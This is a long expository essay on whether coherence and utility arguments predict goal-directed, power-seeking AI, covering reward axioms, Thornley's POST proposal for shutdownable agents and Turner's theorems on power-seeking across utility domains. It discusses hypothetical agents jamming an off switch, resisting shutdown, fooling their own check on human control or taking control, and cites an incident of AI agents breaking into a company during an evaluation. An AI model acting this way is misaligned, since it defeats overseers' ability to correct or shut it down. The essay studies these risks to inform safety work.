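These results limit what designers can ask for, but they also matter for prediction. If an agent maximizes a Markov reward and we sometimes see it press red then blue and sometimes blue then red, we can infer that it would lose nothing by pressing red twice. If it never presses red twice in many trials, it is probably not maximizing a Markov reward on those states.

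### What a sum of rewards requires

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the other end and ask what an agent's preferences must be like for a sum of Markov rewards to represent them. The preferences range over lotteries on finite action-observation histories. If they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function *u* on histories represents them. We can always turn that into a sum by defining the reward for a new step as the utility it adds:

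*r*(step, given the history so far) = *u*(history with the step) − *u*(history without it).

But this reward depends on the entire past, so an agent would need a complete memory to work it out. The reward could also be anything, so the axioms alone still don't let utility maximization make predictions.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add one axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let *t* be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and write *t*·*A* for the history *A* with *t* placed before it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that for all histories *A* and *B*,

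*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) × (*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)),

where γ(*t*) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Placing the same step before two histories can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it or depend on anything else about them. When γ(*t*) is 1, an agent facing an even chance of a wonderful history and a dull one doesn't mind which of the two comes after an extra step of waiting.

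The rest follows quickly. Let *B* be the empty history, with utility 0, and write *r*(*t*) for the utility of *t* on its own. Then

*u*(*t*·*A*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*A*).

Applying this again to each step of *A* in turn makes utility a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends on one step. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the new axiom and the original four.

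The button task violates the new axiom. After red, the agent should prefer blue to red, and after blue it should prefer red to blue. Placing a step in front reverses the preference, which no γ(*t*) allows.

A cautious agent can violate it too. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 from a coin toss and then chooses between 0 and 1. It values a policy at the average total minus λ times the variance of the total. If it always takes 1, the total is 1 or 2, so the average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. If it takes the opposite of what the coin gave, the total is always 1. The second policy is better if 1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ, which means λ > 2, but it requires the agent to remember how the coin landed. Bowling and colleagues note that adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem.

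Other goals violate the original axioms. A taxi company may want to maximize fares, provided that its cars don't run down their batteries on average. Suppose plan A earns 1 and leaves the battery level unchanged, plan B earns 3 and uses one unit of charge, and plan C earns nothing and adds one unit. The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the rule. But on average, an even chance of B or C earns 1.5 and leaves the charge unchanged, while an even chance of A or C earns only 0.5. The company therefore prefers the lottery containing B, which violates independence. Completeness also excludes some goals. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that are never incomparable or incommensurable, so a reward function can't represent the goals of someone who finds that justice and mercy can't be ranked.

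Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh order conditions like these by strength. Each row below adds a stronger condition to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which restricts the utility function more.

| Condition | What it requires | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Any number |
| Memorylessness | The past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures | A reward for each step, which also multiplies everything after it |
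| Additivity | The past never changes how much better one future is than another | The plain sum of a reward for each step |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states count | φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ on states |

An example shows the difference between the second and third rows. Suppose one first step is worth 1 but cuts the value of everything later to a tenth, while another is worth 0 and leaves later value unchanged. The steps that follow can be worth 10 or 5. The better first step with the better continuation is worth 1 + 1 = 2, while the worse first step with the worse continuation is worth 0 + 5 = 5. Memorylessness allows this, but additivity doesn't, because the sum of two better parts is always greater than the sum of two worse ones. Silviu Pitis had already argued, in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), that a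 single fixed discount can't represent all reasonable preferences. In his example, an agent walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff and can jump down but never climb back up.

Final-state utility appears in the last row as a special case of summed reward, where each move earns a reward of φ(new state) − φ(old state). In the sum, the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving φ(final state) − φ(initial state). If φ gives each city a value, the rewards for the three moves of the traveller's round trip add up to zero whatever those values are, so they don't offset the 150 dollars in fares.

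### Promises, lies and ledgers

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that path-obliviousness suits chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics, figure skating or diving, where judges mark how the athlete performs. Many ordinary aims also concern how a result is reached. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour and integrity throughout. If Bob can reach the same final state in two ways, one of which includes a lie that leaves no trace, a utility function on final states must rank both ways equally.

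A Markov reward can express Bob's dislike of lying, for example by subtracting 10 each time he lies, if the state shows which statements are false. A preference for keeping promises is harder to express. Selling his bicycle breaks a promise if Bob told his sister last month that she could have it, and otherwise it isn't wrong. The action is the same in both cases, so a Markov reward can treat them differently only if the current state records the promise. A utility function on final states requires the last state to record both the promise and whether Bob kept it.

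Even then, the agent cares about the record. Byrnes imagines an agent whose utility depends on what a history ledger contains on 1 January 2050. It could do whatever it liked for 25 years, then break into the ledger and change the entries. A ledger that nobody could ever alter would prevent this, but Byrnes thinks we should then say that the agent has preferences about trajectories and that the ledger is just a way of giving it those preferences.

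If the laws of physics are reversible, the final state of the whole world records everything that happened before it, and Byrnes accepts that a preference never to use one's little finger could be equivalent to some absurdly complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. Wentworth answers that his theorem assumes an agent that can observe the entire state, which no real agent can do at that level of detail. If Bob can't detect any difference his lie would leave behind, a utility function over the final states he can distinguish gives him no reason to tell the truth.

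## Reasons to expect preferences about future outcomes

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem rules out some behaviour because it assumes that an agent's preferences depend only on the final state. To forecast an advanced AI's behaviour from such an assumption, we need a reason to think the AI will have preferences of this kind, and the axioms don't provide one.

### Future states and other preferences

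In a 2021 essay, Byrnes distinguished preferences about future states from other kinds of preferences. An agent with preferences about future states chooses between two courses of action by comparing how the world will be after each has ended, typically long after. Other kinds of preferences may also depend on other things, including what happens while the agent is acting.

He applies this to Yudkowsky's diner, who pays to swap slices of pizza and ends up with the original slice. The diner is wasting money if he cares which slice he eats. But he may not care about pizza and may just enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case he is buying cheap entertainment.

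Many ordinary preferences are not about future states. Some people prefer to say what is on their mind, or to hold their fork in their left hand, and no ranking of the states of the world next year expresses either preference. Small changes in wording can also matter. An AI could satisfy a preference that humans *eventually end up* in control by taking power away from everyone now and giving it back much later, but this would not satisfy a preference that humans *remain* in control.

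Byrnes originally called these other preferences "preferences over trajectories", but he dropped the phrase because it confused commenters. He had meant it to cover all preferences, including those over final states, since we can rank trajectories by where they end. The phrase therefore didn't distinguish the two kinds of preference. He now contrasts preferences that are only about the future state of the world with all others.

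One commenter pointed out that the line between states and trajectories also depends on how we divide up time. A pupil who always tries to end up in history class seems to care about states, but a history lesson is itself a sequence of events. Similarly, a pupil who wants breaks spaced evenly through the day seems to care about trajectories, though someone planning a whole school year might treat that day as a single state.

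Byrnes treats the difference as a matter of degree. If an agent acts to bring about a certain state of the world in ten years, an observer who doesn't know which state it wants can still guess that it will seek power. That guess is much less safe if the agent looks only five seconds ahead and gets new preferences every five seconds, and there is no reason to make it if the agent cares only about what it is doing right now.

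The usual arguments work whether an agent cares about one future moment, several, or a total over a long period. They start to fail when the agent's preferences about its immediate actions are stronger than its preferences about what those actions lead to.

### An argument in two parts

Shah's essay now has the title *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, with "entail" in place of "imply". A commenter had suggested the change because "imply" in everyday speech can mean "make likely". In a discussion under the essay in 2026, another commenter divided the argument for danger into two parts:

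1. The agent cares about future outcomes, because of X.
2. If an agent cares about future outcomes and is competent enough, it will favour means such as survival and resources.

On this account, Shah's point is that any forecast that an agent will acquire resources must assume the agent cares about future outcomes. An agent whose only desire is to act at random, without ever planning ahead, can satisfy that desire perfectly without acquiring anything. The forecast is therefore only as good as our reasons to expect the agent to care about future outcomes.

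### Training that grades results

The 2026 discussion began with a comment that other participants attribute to Yudkowsky. He argued that Shah had overlooked how the original argument works. In almost any reinforcement learning environment that rewards later results, a policy that goes in circles earns less reward than one that doesn't. Natural selection has had a similar effect on animals, which mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. Training would remove a preference for histories full of circular trades, although an agent could in principle have one.

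For example, suppose we train a program to make the traveller's decisions for 30 days, starting with $2,000, and grade it on the money left at the end. It finishes with $2,000 if it stays in San Francisco, but with only $500 if it makes the round trip ten times, because the fares total $1,500. A utility function on itineraries can still rank the circular itinerary first, but training that reinforces higher grades will favour staying put.

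Yudkowsky cited as evidence a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack. The attack is reasonable evidence that training can produce agents that pursue distant results, since most steps in a break-in are useful only for what comes later. But it doesn't show that such agents care only about results.

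The commenter who set out the two parts replied that this argument is valid and supplies the missing premise. People may train their AIs in a way that makes them care about outcomes, and already do so when they reward models for answers that a program can check. The commenter strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but notes that nobody has proved they must. The commenter thinks this gap matters for anyone trying to make these AIs safe.

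Other participants disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's argument counts as a "coherence argument". One said the term had always covered a wide range of arguments, including his, while another said it had never covered predictions about how developers will train their systems. Either way, the argument depends on facts about training, which no theorem about preferences can establish.

Grading an agent on results is a reason to expect it to care about them, but a weaker reason to expect it to care about nothing else. Training discourages behaviour that lowers the grade. If visiting San Jose before Berkeley costs the same as visiting them in the opposite order, grading the agent on the money left at the end doesn't discourage a preference between the two routes. And if the graders also deduct points for lying along the way, training may produce a preference about how the agent gets its results.

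Shah later moved partway towards this view. When he wrote his essay, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks using rewards, would lead to human-level AI. He came to think that it might, and so he thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, though he was still unsure whether such training produces goals.

### Designers who want results

Another candidate for X is that people will deliberately build agents with preferences about outcomes, because those agents are the most useful. A designer often knows what she wants to happen but not how to make it happen. If she already knew every step, she could write an ordinary program. For example, a machine can get through many mazes by following one wall, and it needs no preference about where it ends up to do so. Such a machine isn't dangerous, but it can do little besides get through mazes.

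But a system can find good plans without pursuing anything itself. Shah's example is Google Maps, which chooses routes by their consequences and leaves the driving to a person. A critic replied that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it. The critic argued that a system that built its own model would learn that resources help with almost any plan, and that people who carried out its plans without understanding them would just be acting as part of the system.

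Chess programs play better than any human, but the participants knew of none that had shut down other programs on its computer to get more memory. One commenter described a hypothetical case in which this could happen. A chess program learns to consider so many moves early in the game that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system may close other programs to free some up. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the habit. Its only goal is to win at chess, and it doesn't even represent the other programs.

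Designers also care about how an agent gets its results. Many people won't lie even when a lie would help them and they are sure nobody will find out. One participant in these debates adds that an agent known to pursue its long-term aims no matter what will struggle to find others to cooperate with. This gives developers a reason to build agents with visible preferences about their own conduct. The usefulness of results is therefore a better argument for agents that care about both results and conduct than for agents that care only about results.

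### Grace's pressure toward coherence

A third possible reason is that agents tend to become more coherent. Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but points out that forecasts concern probabilities, so coherence could make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out.

She also distinguishes behaviour that an observer can rationalize from an agent that is actually coherent. Imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there and talk. The other couple cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither will let the other choose. The cars behave the same way, and a preference for staying parked fits both. But we expect the quarrelling couple to eventually agree and drive off.

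Something similar can happen inside a single agent. Grace imagines an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant has a reason to change if it is trying to get its user a good membership and save money, but weighs these aims differently in each comparison. We could also interpret its choices as showing that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

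Grace describes three ways such a change could come about. The agent may correct itself, its designers or a selection process may correct it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. Designers may have a reason to intervene even if the agent is coherent. Suppose its owner will pay at most $13 for a red ball, but the agent buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. This is coherent, but the owner has overpaid by $2 and so has a reason to change the agent.

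She expects these changes to reduce waste and so make agents more goal-directed, as with the creature that settles on a fixed rate for trading blue balls for red ones. If a company keeps rotating among three chief executives with different plans, each will undo some of the others' work, even without trying to, so the company would get further by keeping any one of them.

Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. An agent without anything like preferences may be under no such internal pressure. One reply to Grace is that we first need an account of what it means for a real agent to be coherent, which her appeal to internal preferences does not yet give.

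Another problem with using the pressure as X is that it makes an agent more consistent in pursuing what it already cares about. Grace's assistant becomes a better shopper because it already cares about money and memberships. An agent that valued honesty but applied it unevenly might instead become more consistently honest. Grace thinks AI systems will probably start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. She may well be right, but her argument needs this as a premise, and it is a claim about how people will build and train the systems.

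Competition might be a stronger reason, because it can remove agents that care about the wrong things. One participant in the 2026 discussion imagined a pretend stock market for teenagers who don't care about the fake money and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would miss many easy profits. Another participant replied that they would soon run out of money, and the more coherent players would then dominate trading. This argument requires that some players trade profitably, on purpose or by accident, and that money determines who has influence.

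### Whole histories as the domain

Some of Yudkowsky's readers think all this starts from the wrong restriction. They expect very capable AIs to maximize utility over whole trajectories of the universe, or over computations, and they say he never meant utility over future states alone. As evidence, a commenter cites formal work on *corrigibility*, the property of letting people switch an AI off or change its goals. One paper assigns utilities to complete histories of an action, an observation and another action. The preferences over future states in Yudkowsky's examples may therefore be only a simplification.

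They also mention Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who can read people's intentions finds a man stranded in the desert, and will take him to town only if the man will pay on arrival. Once he is in town, paying only makes him poorer. But he may still want the history in which he was the sort of person who pays, because in the other history he dies in the desert. Byrnes replies that decision theory deals with how an agent can satisfy its desires, whatever they are about, so it can't be used to predict what an AI will desire.

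If utility can range over any trajectory, Shah's construction applies again, so this view needs some other restriction. One of its defenders adds that simpler utility functions are more likely, because something in the machine has to implement the function. Some people hope for an AI with preferences about how things happen, and he challenges them to write down its utility function, which may turn out to be so complex that training is unlikely to produce it. Without writing it down, they can easily imagine a different trade-off in every case and conclude that the AI would always behave well.

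Using different functions in different situations would not solve the problem. Whichever function the AI was using could give it a reason to rewrite its code so that it never switched to another.

### Agents that care about both

Byrnes thinks a powerful AI will need preferences about the distant future, but can have other preferences as well. His example is an AI that gives each plan one score for how well it fits "there will be lots of paperclips" and another for how well it fits "humans will remain in control", and then combines the two. Such an AI could still invent things and make long-range plans. It would have a reason not to rewrite itself to ignore humans, because that plan would score very low on keeping humans in control.

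We can't predict what this AI will do without knowing how it combines the scores. Suppose a plan's total is the number of paperclips it yields, in millions, minus a penalty *L* if humans lose control. The best plan that keeps humans in control yields 3 million paperclips, and the best plan that doesn't yields 50 million. The AI leaves humans in control only if

3 > 50 − *L*,

which means that *L* must be greater than 47. If it later discovers a way to make 500 million by taking control, a penalty of 47 or even 400 will no longer be enough. An unspecified mixture of preferences therefore rules out neither obedience nor a takeover.

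It also matters what the AI means by "control". A critic argued that the AI would come to plan ways to fool whatever part of it recognizes human control. Byrnes answers with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it, because she judges plans by her own understanding of what they do to the forest. He grants that her colleague Ahmed, who shares her goal, might disagree with her about unusual cases, and each might think the other was exploiting a mistake. He says it is an open problem how an AI should extend such concepts to unfamiliar situations.

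### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Designers might instead try to give an agent a restricted set of preferences that predicts one particular thing. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a restriction meant to keep agents from resisting shutdown. A trajectory here is roughly the agent's life, a sequence of states and actions that ends when someone shuts it down. The agent satisfies *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST) if

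1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

Lacking a preference in this sense is different from giving two things the same utility. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If a random choice meant equal utility, pistachio would have the same utility as both kinds of mint, even though this person prefers one kind to the other. Their preferences violate completeness, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

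Thornley deliberately gives up completeness. Two theorems show that, under conditions that seem innocuous, agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when they are shut down. If such an agent is exactly indifferent between early and late shutdown, adding a single paperclip to the outcome with late shutdown can give it a reason to resist being shut down early.

With some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls *Neutrality+*. Roughly, the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. It behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect the chance of shutdown at any moment.

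Suppose an agent that wants paperclips will make 10 if shutdown comes early and 30 if it comes late, and that the two are equally likely. It could jam the off switch. The work would cost it two paperclips either way, but would raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. An ordinary maximizer compares

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 with 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 28 = 26,

and jams the switch. A neutral agent compares 10 with 8 and 30 with 28, and leaves it alone.

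This works whether the agent wants paperclips or more money in its user's bank account. Thornley argues that POST should therefore be easier to train than good values, which depend on complicated human preferences. But a neutral agent could still disable the switch for other reasons. If the copper in the switch's wiring were worth one paperclip, the agent would get 11 paperclips instead of 10, or 31 instead of 30, by removing the copper.

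To train POST, Thornley proposes giving an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, while preventing it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Since the agent can't alternate between lengths without knowing its earlier choices, it learns to choose at random. Thornley and coauthors found that this worked in simple reinforcement learning agents, but their result doesn't show whether it would work in much more capable ones.

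Another worry is that an agent might complete its preferences to avoid exploitation. Someone with the ice cream preferences above could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. Thornley answers that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint if it previously gave up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a designer only needs the agent to behave this way.

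POST applies to whole trajectories and still rules out some behaviour. An agent that always chose the longer of two trajectories would violate it, although Shah's construction could supply a utility function for that choice. But POST allows any ranking of trajectories of the same length, including one that puts a fixed sequence of twitches at the top. It can help us predict that an agent won't give up resources to avoid shutdown, but we can predict almost nothing from it about what the agent will do before it is shut down.

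## How the choice of domain decides whether power-seeking follows

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized the guess that an agent with unknown long-term plans will seek power. They take any utility function, reassign its values among the outcomes in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open. Turner later applied the method to other domains and found that the same agent in the same world can have an overwhelming tendency to avoid shutdown or none at all, depending on the domain chosen.

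### Counting reassignments

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose his utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
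| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Pac-Man should stay alive under four of the six functions. The six functions form an *orbit*, the set of all functions we can get from one utility function by reassigning its values among the outcomes.

The result doesn't depend on the numbers. Take any function that ranks death strictly first. If we swap the values of death and the cherry, we get a function that ranks the cherry first, and if we swap the values of death and the apple, we get one that ranks the apple first. Since we can undo each swap, two different starting functions never lead to the same result. Every orbit therefore contains at least twice as many functions that strictly favour going right as functions that strictly favour going left. In general, if one action leads to a single outcome and another lets the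 agent reach any of *n* others, then in every orbit at least

*n*/(*n* + 1)

of the functions rate the second action at least as highly as the first. (We can't say "more highly" because of ties. A constant function is alone in its orbit and favours neither action.)

If the less flexible action also leads to several outcomes, the outcomes available after the other action must contain *n* separate copies of that set. This condition can fail when the outcomes are random. Suppose one action shows the agent an orange or a purple light with equal probability, and another shows it a red, green or blue light with equal probability. No reassignment turns an even lottery over two outcomes into an even lottery over three, so the method can't compare these actions.

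Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes in which each state has a reward. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If γ is the discount factor, *V*\*(*s*) the best discounted total the agent can achieve from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) the reward in *s* itself, then

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)).

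Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect, and the factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw. If the agent can instead either stay in the state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the starting state has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

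The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future and have at least two states in which they could remain forever. For any such state, every orbit contains at least as many reward functions that make it optimal to end up elsewhere as make it optimal to end up there. An agent can still pass through a state without ending up there, as a robot might cross the middle of a room. But researchers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that prefers to end up elsewhere must never enter it.

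The optimal action can still differ from the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. With independent uniform rewards, the action that leads to more power is optimal with probability only 1/3, because for most reward functions it is a detour. Often we can't even rank an agent's options by power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which allows any utility function over the final outcomes of a finite decision tree, concludes that in such cases instrumental convergence doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. It says predictions should be better for agents that have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

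### One machine in three domains

Imagine a machine with a lamp and two buttons, red and green. At the first step it either switches itself off or stays on. At each of the next two steps it presses a button. If the machine is on, the lamp takes the colour of the button. If it is off, the lamp stays dark whatever it presses. (A machine that is off would not normally press anything, but the mathematical model gives the agent an action at every step, including steps at which its actions make no difference.)

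Suppose we draw each outcome's utility independently from the same continuous distribution, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the best. How likely is it that the machine should stay on?

When preferences range over action-observation histories, the machine can press red-red, red-green, green-red or green-green whether it switches off or stays on. Each choice therefore has four possible outcomes, so staying on is optimal with probability 1/2.

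When preferences range over observation histories, the presses themselves don't count. The machine sees a dark lamp twice if it switches off, whatever it does afterwards, but it can still produce four different sequences of colours if it stays on. Staying on therefore allows four of the five possible histories, so it is optimal with probability 4/5.

If preferences range over final states, only the lamp's last colour matters. Switching off leads to a dark lamp, and staying on leads to a red or a green one, so staying on is optimal with probability 2/3.

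Counting over orbits gives the same answers. There are 120 ways to assign five different values to the five observation histories, and the dark history gets the highest value in 24 of them.

The gap widens if the machine has more choices to make after the first step.

| Domain | Outcomes after switching off | Outcomes after staying on | Staying on optimal | The same with *k* later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
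| Action-observation histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Observation histories | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 2^*k*/(2^*k* + 1) |
| Final states | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With ten later choices, the probability for observation histories is 1,024/1,025, while the other two don't change.

If each reward depends only on the lamp's current colour, adding up rewards gives the same result here as a utility function on final states. Red followed by green can't earn more than the better of red twice and green twice, so the machine only has to compare staying dark, red twice and green twice. This is why a reward on states produces a weaker tendency than an arbitrary utility function on observation histories, even though both take the whole run into account.

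Each narrower domain merges some outcomes that the wider domain distinguished. If we stop counting the presses, the four outcomes after switching off become one, and staying on gains an advantage. If we also ignore every colour but the last, the four outcomes after staying on become two, and part of the advantage disappears. If preferences depend only on whether the lamp is lit at the end, each side has one outcome and the probability is 1/2 again. A narrower domain can therefore make power-seeking either more or less common.

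### Turner's pixel world

Turner's own example has far larger numbers. An agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can choose among 10,000 pixels at each of the remaining 49 steps, which gives it 10,000^49 = 10^196 possible observation histories. For every utility function on observation histories, at least

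10^196/(10^196 + 1)

of the functions in its orbit make flipping the second pixel at least as good as dying.

The agent doesn't have to die for the result to apply. Suppose that flipping the first pixel only limits it to two pixels from then on. It can then still produce 2^49 observation histories, or about 5.6 × 10^14. The histories available after flipping the second pixel contain about 1.8 × 10^181 separate copies of that set, so the functions that favour keeping full control outnumber the rest by at least that factor. (Turner gives 10^182, because he rounds 2^49 down to 10^14.)

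To compare domains, Turner shrinks the image to 2 by 2 pixels. Over observation histories, the ratio in favour of survival is then 4^49 to 1, or about 3 × 10^29 to 1. He next gives the agent a reward that depends only on the current state, which includes the image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent can stay in its last state forever, so if it maximizes average reward, only that state matters. Turner counts 16 possible final images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, so at least 16/17 of each orbit favours survival. This assumes that the agent can reach all 16 images. If it starts with a blank image and has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, it always ends with an even number of flipped pixels, which leaves eight images and lowers the fraction to 8/9. In both cases, the tendency is far weaker than over observation histories.

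Over action-observation histories, the count is 4^49 on each side and the tendency disappears. Turner summarizes that instrumental convergence is strong for utility functions on observation histories, moderate for those on states, and nonexistent for those on action-observation histories. He adds that an optimal agent with a random utility function on observation histories might be much more dangerous than one with a random reward function on states. An optimal agent with a random utility function on action-observation histories would appear to twitch at random, like Shah's robot.

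### Why ignoring actions breaks the symmetry

We can write a utility function on the lamp machine's action-observation histories as eight numbers, with the four histories after switching off on the left and the four after staying on on the right. The function

(0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0)

makes it best to stay on and press red, then green. If we exchange the two halves, we get

(0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0),

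which makes it best to switch off and then press the same buttons. The same exchange turns the second function back into the first. It pairs off the functions in every orbit, so switching off and staying on are strictly optimal for exactly the same number of them.

A utility function on observations must assign the same number to all four histories that follow switching off, because they look the same. The second function above doesn't, so the exchange produces a function outside the domain. Swaps of whole observation histories are still possible, but they favour staying on. For example, the function (1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0), which makes switching off best, has four counterparts that make staying on best, one for each sequence of colours.

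If an agent has more than two actions, caring about the actions themselves can even make survival unlikely. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player can first move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every first move except down is fatal. If the agent cares only about its first action, and we draw the five rewards at random, it has a 4/5 chance of choosing a fatal move. If it cares about what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most reassignments make it go down, because a living player can reach many more screens.

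They regard an agent whose choices depend on its actions in this way as less worrying but also less useful. Some proposed AI designs choose actions by how much a human overseer would approve of them, and Turner's result gives a reason to expect less power-seeking from those designs. The result doesn't guarantee this, because the overseer could approve of actions that gain power.

Chess programs, for example, usually look several moves ahead, assign a number to each position they could reach, and use these numbers to choose a move. When programmers replaced the numbers with random ones, a program that looked further ahead still consistently beat one that looked less far. Beal and Smith, who described this effect, explained that a move that leaves a player with many further moves is more likely to leave a winning one among them. A program that looks further ahead tends to choose moves that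 lead to many positions, because the best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few. This tendency disappears if the program assigns random numbers only to the positions directly after its own move, because each move then leads to one position.

### Observations and states that record actions

The tendency can disappear even when utility still ranges over observation histories. Suppose the lamp machine has a display that shows the last button it pressed, even when the machine is off. The four sequences of presses after switching off now produce different observations, so switching off and staying on each lead to four observation histories, and staying on is optimal with probability 1/2. Turner notes that we can do this in general by including each action in the next observation. A utility function on observation histories can then depend on anything that a utility function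 on action-observation histories can.

The same can happen when utility is defined over states. Turner says that if the laws of physics are reversible and the agent observes everything, every sequence of actions leads to a different world-state. Then there are as many final states after switching off as after staying on, so even a utility function on final states produces no tendency to stay on.

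Being able to undo each action isn't enough to remove the agent's tendency to seek power. In the pixel world, an agent that is still alive can undo a flip by flipping the same pixel again. But flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the final state doesn't show which sequence of actions the agent took. To remove the tendency, the final state has to show what the agent did, as the whole physical world would if it included traces of the agent's movements.

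Reversible laws don't remove the tendency if the agent can observe only part of the world. Each sequence of presses may leave the air around the lamp machine moving slightly differently, but if its only sensor detects the colour of the lamp, all four sequences look the same after it switches off. The probability that a utility function on its observations favours staying on is therefore still 4/5. Wentworth's point that no real agent can observe the whole state gives us some reason to think the tendency survives in a reversible world.

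Utility can also depend on actions indirectly, if it depends on the agent's policy as well as its observations. If the agent chooses its actions without randomness, its policy and observations together determine what it did, so the utility function can again distinguish the four sequences of presses after switching off.

### Utility that depends on features

Designers usually reward a few features, such as points scored or resources collected, because nobody would choose a separate reward for each state in a world with a trillion states. Turner therefore asks what happens if utility is a weighted sum of features and we reassign only the weights. He uses three small grids in which the agent goes one of two ways and can stop on any square it reaches.

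On the first grid, the agent can reach two squares by going left and three by going right. If each square has its own reward, his theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favours going right, because two separate copies of the left side don't fit into three squares. With independent random rewards, the probability would be 3/5. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shapes on the squares. The only shape on the left is a triangle, while the right has a circle and a star. If a set of weights strictly favours going left, swapping the triangle's weight with either the circle's or the star's gives a set that strictly favours going right. So going right is at least as good as going left in at least 2/3 of each orbit, which means the features have strengthened the tendency to go right.

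Defining utility over features can also weaken the case that power-seeking follows. If the only feature is whether the agent is alive or dead, reassigning the weights leaves one utility function that favours life for each one that favours death, even if a living agent could reach a thousand states.

On the second grid, the features are a square's coordinates. Going up leads to (0, 1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and some other squares. Whenever the weights make going up strictly better, exchanging the two weights makes going right strictly better, so going right is at least as good as going up for at least half of each orbit.

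The argument no longer works on the third grid, although the two sides look equally good. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then to (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). Suppose the weights are −1 and −2. The agent can get 1 or 3 by going left, but only −1 or −3 by going right. If we swap the weights, it can get 2 or 3 by going left, but only −2 or −3 by going right. Reassigning the weights can't make them positive, so every function in this orbit favours going left.

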